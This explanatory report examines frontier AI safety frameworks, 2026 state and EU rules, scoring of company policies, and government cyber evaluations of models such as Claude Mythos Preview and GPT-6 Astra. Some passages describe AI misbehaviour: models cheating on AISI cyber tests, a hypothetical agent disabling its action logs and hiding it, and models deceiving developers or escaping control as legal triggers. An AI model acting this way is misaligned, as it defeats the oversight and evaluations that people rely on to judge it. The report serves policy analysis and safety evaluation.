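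Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. In April it gave the Trust the power to request a review at other times and to approve the choice of reviewers. A July amendment weakened the requirement for openness inside the company. Anthropic now has to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with ordinary clearance could see it.

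### Marginal risk and the ratchet

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old footnote both depend on *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds to what is already available. If criminals can already download a model that writes working attack code, a second model with the same skill helps them very little. Marginal risk differs from uplift in that it concerns the danger to the world as a whole rather than what one person can do.

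A company can also build this comparison into its thresholds, without a separate clause about competitors. Meta's "uniquely enable" test worked this way until the company replaced it in 2026. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold concerns the expected harm that a model adds, so whether a model reaches it may depend on whether the company includes rivals' models in the baseline. One advantage of OpenAI's clause is that OpenAI must announce when it uses it, whereas a company can interpret a threshold in private.

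Marginal reasoning makes sense for a single release but can fail over a series of them. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic cyberattack. A company releases a model that raises this by 5%, to 1.05%, and reasonably calls the increase small. The next company takes 1.05% as its starting point and raises it by another 5%. After ten such releases the yearly chance is about 1.63% (1% × 1.05^10), and after fifteen it is more than double the original, even though every company described its own contribution accurately.

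The risk ratchets up because each increase becomes part of the baseline for the next decision. This is how the "risk creep" described by the Frontier Model Forum could happen. A fixed baseline would prevent it. If the ten companies had agreed to keep the risk no more than 20% above its original level, the first three releases would have brought it to about 1.16%, and the fourth would have exceeded the limit, at about 1.22%. The fourth company would have to hold back a model no more dangerous than the three its competitors had just released. It would have little reason to accept this unless someone could enforce the limit on everyone.

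The example assumes that old models remain available and that defences do not improve, though faster software repairs could lower the risk between releases. It also assumes that each later model gives attackers something new, because ten models with identical skills would not each add 5%. Even so, a company that reports only its own 5% leaves out the total risk, which is what matters to the public. Anthropic's duty to discuss absolute risk would help, since the tenth company would also have to report the 1.63%.

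### Whether stopping alone would help

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it pauses while others continue, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said in its policy that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was also arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

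A second argument concerns honesty. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if its staff concluded that a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund note that this gave the company a reason not to reach that conclusion. Staff should find it easier to report high risk if doing so no longer automatically stops the company's work.

Critics reply that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just as the promise was becoming relevant. Breaking it would have damaged the company's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. A pause would have been a believable warning because of the sacrifice involved, and it might have moved governments to act. Williams and Freund doubt that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports and roadmap,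 and think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund still viewed the new policy fairly positively. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. This is a reasonable defence of dropping the promise, but it does not explain why Anthropic promised so little in its place. They suggest, for example, that Anthropic could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals without committing to stop if others continued.

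They also point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. For future models, it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, which it says will often be the case, because it would now go ahead with the weaker safeguards instead of keeping the strong ones.

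Part of this dispute is about facts that outsiders could eventually check, such as how far ahead the leading company is. If its closest competitor is three months behind, a six-month pause delays the first dangerous model by about three months, because the competitor will have built one by then. If the competitor is a year behind, the company could pause for six months to build safeguards and still be first.

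How much a company loses by acting alone is another such fact. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring carries a computing overhead of about 20%. OpenAI has also paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and said that this hurt its competitive position. Companies will find it harder to argue that even a short pause would do them too much harm if OpenAI lost few customers and little of its lead, and easier if a competitor overtook it because of the pause. It would also help to know whether any competitor or government became more cautious in response, since critics of Anthropic's change expect a pause to work partly as a warning.

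The critics will have been right if Anthropic repeatedly reports a high absolute risk and its board approves each release because competitors are doing the same. It would count in Anthropic's favour if it delayed a valuable model while a competitor was catching up, even though its policy didn't require the delay.

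## 2026: what the new laws require, and how outsiders score the frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic could legally loosen their promises because the promises were voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a risk framework and follow it. New York will require the same from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union already requires developers of the most advanced models to manage severe risks, and most of the leading American companies have signed a code of practice on how to comply.

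A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore face a fine. But it still writes the framework, and under all four sets of rules chooses its own thresholds.

### Four sets of rules

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Before the bill passed, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 in order to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million.

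New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says this version is closer to California's law than the original version was but still differs in important ways, above all in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits.

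| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they and their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10^25 operations |
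| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | The same, but described "in detail" | The same as California | Keep it "state-of-the-art" and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
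| Checks on compliance | No audit | No audit | Independent audit every year | The company assesses its own adherence at least every 12 months |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York, in the bill's engrossed text | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Legal duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

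Lawyers disagree about how consistent the state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call them part of an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model. The second description seems more accurate, since the three laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words. A company could probably write one framework for all three states. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

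The revenue test exempts some well-funded developers from the framework requirement. A hypothetical start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and sold only $100 million of services would not need a framework in any of the three states. It would still have to report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether such definitions need updating, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

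### The duty to follow a framework, and who sets the threshold

SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses only internally (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The company must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". The law sets no capability level at which safeguards become compulsory, and no risk level at which a company must hold a model back.

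Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first company's framework says it will restrict any model that at least 30% of untrained volunteers could use to take over a test network. The second company's framework says it will restrict any model that gives "significant" help. In a trial, 31% of volunteers succeed with each model, and both companies release without restrictions. California could fine the first company for breaking its framework, but it would have a much harder case against the second, which could reply that it did not consider the help significant.

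The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a developer that commits to a specific number takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids.

New York's law might reduce this problem. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California's Law* treats the two states' framework duties as identical, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The act also creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office could decide that "significant help" is not detailed enough, but it would still be judging the company's description, not setting the threshold.

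Companies can also change their frameworks, but in all three states they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No regulator has to approve the change, and the laws don't appear to stop a company from relaxing a threshold, releasing a model under the new version and publishing its reasons three weeks later. The company would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it released the model.

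Anthropic and OpenAI each have a legal framework as well as a voluntary policy, so it is also somewhat unclear which document they must comply with. The duty applies most clearly to the legal framework. But SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that praised its voluntary safeguards while ignoring them could break the law, unless its statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

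Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. A million-dollar fine is well under 1% of the cost of training a state-of-the-art model. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so injured people and campaigners cannot sue under it. SB 53 probably affects large companies mainly through publicity and through their own lawyers, who now have to read the framework before a release.

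### How the states define catastrophe

All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
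- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The laws' definition covers models that help a person with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts largely alone. The invented "Assistant", which finds a flaw in a water utility's maintenance server while a gang directs the attack, would seem to fall outside the definition even if the attack cost $2 billion. The "Operator", which needs only to be told the goal, would probably fall inside it. Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds cover help to people, so they go further than these laws require.

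The laws are stricter about comparisons with competitors. They do not count the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but it cannot use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions for making a weapon. This removes one form of the marginal reasoning that lets risk increase from one release to the next.

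Companies must also consider dangers that could arise before a model is released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In New York, the state's office has to agree to a different schedule. California's summaries are exempt from public records requests. They matter because a model might first escape its monitoring inside the company.

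SB 53 protects the employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on any investigation. An employee may be the only person who knows that a company has skipped a test, so these measures could do more than the published framework to reveal violations.

### Which incidents a company must report

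The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury resulting from tampering with model weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model. The only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

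In a hypothetical case, an AI agent working inside a company switches off the software that records its actions and hides this from the staff. An engineer notices a gap in the records on 1 June. By 4 June the team has good reason to believe that a reportable deception occurred, and on 20 June it has proof. Illinois would require a report by 7 June, and New York probably would too, because their deadlines can run from a reasonable belief. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The company might therefore have to report by 19 June, or it could argue that it discovered the incident only when it had proof, which would make the deadline 5 July.

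Companies would not have to report many events that worry security staff, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, or the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. An attack on one hospital's computers by a criminal directing a model would probably fall outside the definition as well. Under these definitions, officials are more likely to receive too few reports than to be buried in minor ones, which the Frontier Model Forum has warned could happen under broad reporting duties. Most early warnings will remain in the companies' voluntary channel.

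The public will see only anonymised totals, published in annual reports. California's first report is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

The EU code requires more detail and a longer follow-up. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory must report the timeline, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This addresses the Forum's concern that fear of liability makes companies keep quiet, though it does not promise immunity.

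### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

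The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises or by restricting notes and copies. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

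This would help if a company skipped a test its framework promised. An auditor who asked for the test records would notice, while an outsider reading the published summary might never do so. An Illinois General Assembly version of the bill from before final passage also set the same fines for failing to get an audit as for failing to follow the framework.

The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, however, and a company with undemanding thresholds can comply easily. If the framework requires extra safeguards only when a model can attack every hardened system, an audit will confirm that the company followed its rule, but the public will learn little about danger. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Even with the ban on financial interests, an auditor will ordinarily want to be rehired the next year, which is a familiar weakness in financial auditing.

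### Justifying a threshold in Europe

The EU comes closest to regulating what a framework contains. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a signatory must consider a common list of risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must define tiers for these risks, explain why it considers the tiers suitable, and describe the protections it would need at each one. It fully assesses each model before putting it on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

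Some of the other required contents are unusual. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached, and state its assumptions. It may base the estimate partly on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must also explain whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

The signatory still defines the tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, but it must defend its choices to the AI Office, which receives the unredacted framework. The "state-of-the-art" standard also changes over time. If several companies adopt a better safeguard, a signatory that ignores it will find its own framework harder to defend. A near miss involving another company's similar model can also oblige a signatory to review whether its own framework is still adequate, which gives companies a legal reason to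 pay attention to what happens at their rivals.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories gain a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and other companies must show it by different means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code. Meta, the only other member of the Frontier Model Forum, has not signed, and neither have DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. IBM and Mistral AI have signed, although both had missed the deadline they accepted at Seoul for publishing their frameworks.

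Meta still has to meet the law's underlying duties. From August 2026 the Commission could request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These powers, and fines tied to turnover, are a much stronger threat than anything in the state laws. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in annual revenue.

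### Government testing and a draft American standard

American companies cooperate with federal testing by agreement. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research, but no power to block a release.

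Such tests can still improve a company's assessment. Government staff may know about weapons or attackers from classified work that the company cannot see, and they do not profit from a release. But a company that disagrees with their findings can release its model anyway. The state laws do not change this, since they require a large developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved but do not require it to use any particular one.

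Companies and officials also have no agreed American standard for judging a framework, but work on one began in 2026. In June, ANSI, which accredits American standards developers, published *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), inviting industry, government, academics and civil society to help write the standard. INCITS 594, titled *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*, is meant to cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, publicly supported the project.

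If the group finishes INCITS 594, the state laws could make it important, because they require each framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company that departed from the published standard would have to explain why, and an Illinois auditor could compare the company's framework with the standard. The standard would still be voluntary, and companies that helped to write it might resist any definition of "significant" help that their next model would meet. The project is separate from the plan for an industry standards authority that emerged later in 2026.

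### How outsiders score the companies

While governments wrote these laws, researchers had begun to grade companies on their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had accepted the 2023 commitments. It broke the eight promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 published frameworks against practices in other safety-critical industries. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* assesses each company more broadly, and a panel of experts assigns the grades.

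| Assessment | Sample | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies | A rubric based on the eight White House commitments | OpenAI highest at 83%; the average was a little over half |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks | 65 criteria on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk | Between 8% and 35% |
| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 | Eight companies | 35 indicators in six areas | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or D- for the other five |

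The results differ so much mainly because the assessors asked different questions. A company can score well on the White House commitments by publishing reports and joining shared projects, but to score well with Stelling and colleagues it needs features that are normal in fields such as aviation or nuclear power, including a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Almost no company had such a limit, and most also lacked a capability threshold for pausing development and a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

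Companies can partly defend omitting a numerical limit, because they lack the accident records that aviation regulators rely on, but this does not explain the other two omissions. They could also close much of the shortfall by copying their competitors. Stelling and colleagues found that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in the 12 frameworks.

The lowest scores in the White House study were for protecting model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies received zero. Those 11 had published nothing that earned a point, though they could still have had security measures. Companies may reasonably avoid publishing details of their defences that could help thieves. But if they publish nothing, the public can't tell which companies have excellent security and which have none, so the researchers wanted commitments to come with verifiable disclosure.

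METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the companies' policies side by side without grading them, under headings such as capability thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting development. Readers can see which companies address a topic and how firmly they commit, without having to accept METR's weighting of the topics. But a weak promise and a strong one can both appear as examples of the same common element.

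None of these methods measures whether a company has made a disaster less likely. The *AI Safety Index* gave equal grades to the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Yet in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests seven months later, only Google's model, the oldest of the three, had safeguards that were easy to break. Google DeepMind objected to an earlier edition of the index, saying its safety work went well beyond what the index captured.

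The new laws will also make the scores harder to interpret. Large developers in California must now publish frameworks and summaries of their assessments, so their disclosure scores should rise even if they change nothing about their models. Researchers who want to know whether risk has fallen will need to repeat the same practical tests over several years, such as measuring how much it costs to break a safeguard or how much a model helps a novice on a test network.

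Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 against ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance, on a four-level scale. It found only partial or vague agreement, and questioned whether a law centred on disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

### A dispute over OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at this level, the framework required safeguards against criminals and against the model itself acting deceptively or undermining human control, and that OpenAI had released the model without the second kind.

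OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the additional safeguards only when a model had both High cyber ability and the ability to act independently over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown the latter. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

The exchange did not settle which reading was correct. Only California's Attorney General can take the question to court, so The Midas Project could not. OpenAI was also in a stronger position than most defendants, since it had written the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result. An auditor of the kind Illinois will require could examine the test records, but would still have to interpret the same ambiguous sentence. The simplest remedy would be for OpenAI to rewrite the sentence before releasing another model at that level.

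## April to December 2026: from test results to release decisions

In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards one programming model needed. Within months, developers had models that could take over a whole simulated company network without help, and had to decide whether to release them at all. In April, Anthropic withheld one such model from the public. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling newer models to anyone, with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous uses.

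### What each kind of test can show

Developers often test a model's hacking ability before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards block. They often test it a third time shortly before release, because late training can change the model. The table draws on the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risk.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
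|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks (questions or small tasks that software marks) | Which of several models does better on the same tasks | Differences between strong models once they all score near the top |
| Agent tasks, such as capture-the-flag puzzles | Whether the model has a particular skill and can use real hacking tools | Whether it would manage without being told exactly what to look for |
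| Cyber ranges | Whether it can link many steps into one attack and recover from mistakes | Whether human defenders would stop it |
| Expert red-teaming | Abilities that nobody thought to put in a standard test | How the model compares with others, since results depend on the experts |
| Controlled trials with volunteers | How much the model helps people, compared with a search engine | What the newest model can do, because trials are slow |

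Benchmarks also vary in whether they measure a model's knowledge of hacking, its ability to hack, or its refusal of harmful requests. A model that does well on refusal tests may still be very good at hacking.

The Forum wants developers to test models on bottlenecks such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a network, and attacking a hardened target alone. A model that does several of these much better than existing tools has probably reached a threshold.

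By mid-2026 the cheaper tests were becoming less informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed every task in CyBench, a benchmark that three of the Forum's six members had cited. Meserole told Congress in June that many public cyber benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which so many models score near the maximum that the results no longer reveal improvements. A perfect score gives a developer only a lower limit on what a model can do.

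High scores can also mislead when models cheat. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find the hidden text in a file that the testers had left readable by mistake. Software that checks only the answer would count this as a successful break-in, so someone has to read through what the model did.

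### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have lacked the ability or just the luck, time or tools.

A model can fail a test by chance even if it is capable of the task. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and testers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Real attackers can also keep trying. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts on average, a criminal who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

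If testers have set the model up badly, it will keep failing for the same reason however often they repeat the test, and only better elicitation can fix that.

Test results depend heavily on how long testers let a model work. AISI measures this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It allowed Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens on easier puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on its cyber ranges. The model's performance on the ranges was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changed how capable models appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

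One of AISI's tests shows how quickly a failed result can become outdated. Mythos Preview at first could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly attempted the industrial part. A newer version of the model then completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

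A developer that argues its model is safe because it can't do something therefore has to show how hard it tried to make the model do it. It should at least report how many attempts it made, how much computation it allowed, which tools it provided and whether it removed the model's refusals. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024. By the end of 2026, the leading developers could no longer make this argument about their best models' hacking abilities and had to argue instead that their safeguards would work.

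### Who signs off

According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership still makes release decisions with advice from an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy normally approve the risk report. Neither company needs the agreement of outside testers such as AISI.

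### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the company said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, some decades old. Anthropic gave the model to software makers in Project Glasswing so they could find and fix such flaws.

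AISI also tested the model, which succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag puzzles. No model could solve these before April 2025. AISI then tried it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

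AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because the test range had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts.

The flaws that Anthropic reported in real software were stronger evidence of danger than the range result. Most developers' cyber thresholds refer to zero-days or well-protected targets. The Last Ones, the range, was not well protected and did not test whether a model could find unknown flaws in widely used programs. A company that looked only at the range result could have argued that the model was still below its threshold.

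Withholding the model could not keep similar abilities out of circulation for long. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI found the two models about equally capable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI thought such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general progress in models' ability to program and work independently. If so, companies that make their models better at programming are likely to make them better at hacking too.

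AISI found that the open (freely downloadable) models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, criminals could have downloaded a model about as capable as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the recent "jumps" made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's decision probably gave defenders a few months' head start, which is valuable if they use it to repair their software.

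### Whether the advance was on trend

Meserole told Congress that these abilities were impressive but "on trend". His main evidence was scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real software bugs. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93%, which he described as only slightly above the projection.

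These figures support him on general programming, and they are relevant to cyber risk if hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming skill. But they make progress look smoother than it was, because scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%. Leading models' failure rate on the tasks halved from about 40% at the start of 2025 to about 20% a year later. It then fell by almost two-thirds in roughly three months, to 7% for Mythos Preview. Part of this drop was catching up, since models had been behind the forecast in January.

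Meserole also described the growing number of zero-days found by AI systems. In 2024 a team in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a model to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days in late spring 2025, and Google had found about 20 by that August. If we treat this as 20-fold growth in a year, the same rate would give about 150 by April 2026, but Anthropic reported thousands. The projects had different budgets and targets, so the comparison is crude, but it gives little support for a steady trend.

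The best test of the claim is to measure hacking ability directly. AISI does this by estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of the cyber tasks it can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take human experts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it about 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though The Decoder notes that the estimates for both models are very uncertain because they had saturated AISI's tests.

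Meserole was right that policymakers should have expected AI systems to become capable hackers. But when he testified in June, the cyber evidence was already against his claim that there had been no sudden jump. A company that had planned its safeguards around AISI's estimate from the previous November would have introduced them too late.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It increased its testing of safeguards and security controls to match. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI then released Astra as its first model at the Critical level. It also reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and found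 exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found a large improvement in GPT-6 Astra over OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results from FrontierCyber, a test in which a model has to find new flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
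|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results leave some doubt about whether Astra meets the zero-day part of the Critical definition, because it failed more than half of the hard challenges and all of the elite ones. AISI's next test was closer to the other part, which concerns carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

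AISI spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's cyber team writes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to find out whether models could discover an attack path for themselves.

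| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

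GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But AISI ran every attempt on the same network, so the result is much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several other limits:

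- The network had automatic security controls, but no security staff watching for an attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. This left fewer places to attack, but also less for the models to search.

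AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems reasonable, since the models devised their own attack on a network that specialists had tried to secure. The evidence is weakest for the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's definition, because the setup error spared the models part of the work of breaking in. AISI plans to test the break-in separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and another inside. It also considers the results a minimum estimate of the models' abilities, because they can probably do more than this range required.

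AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models "blew through" it. The range took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it, which is worrying for anyone who builds tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or better instructions.

### From the rating to the release

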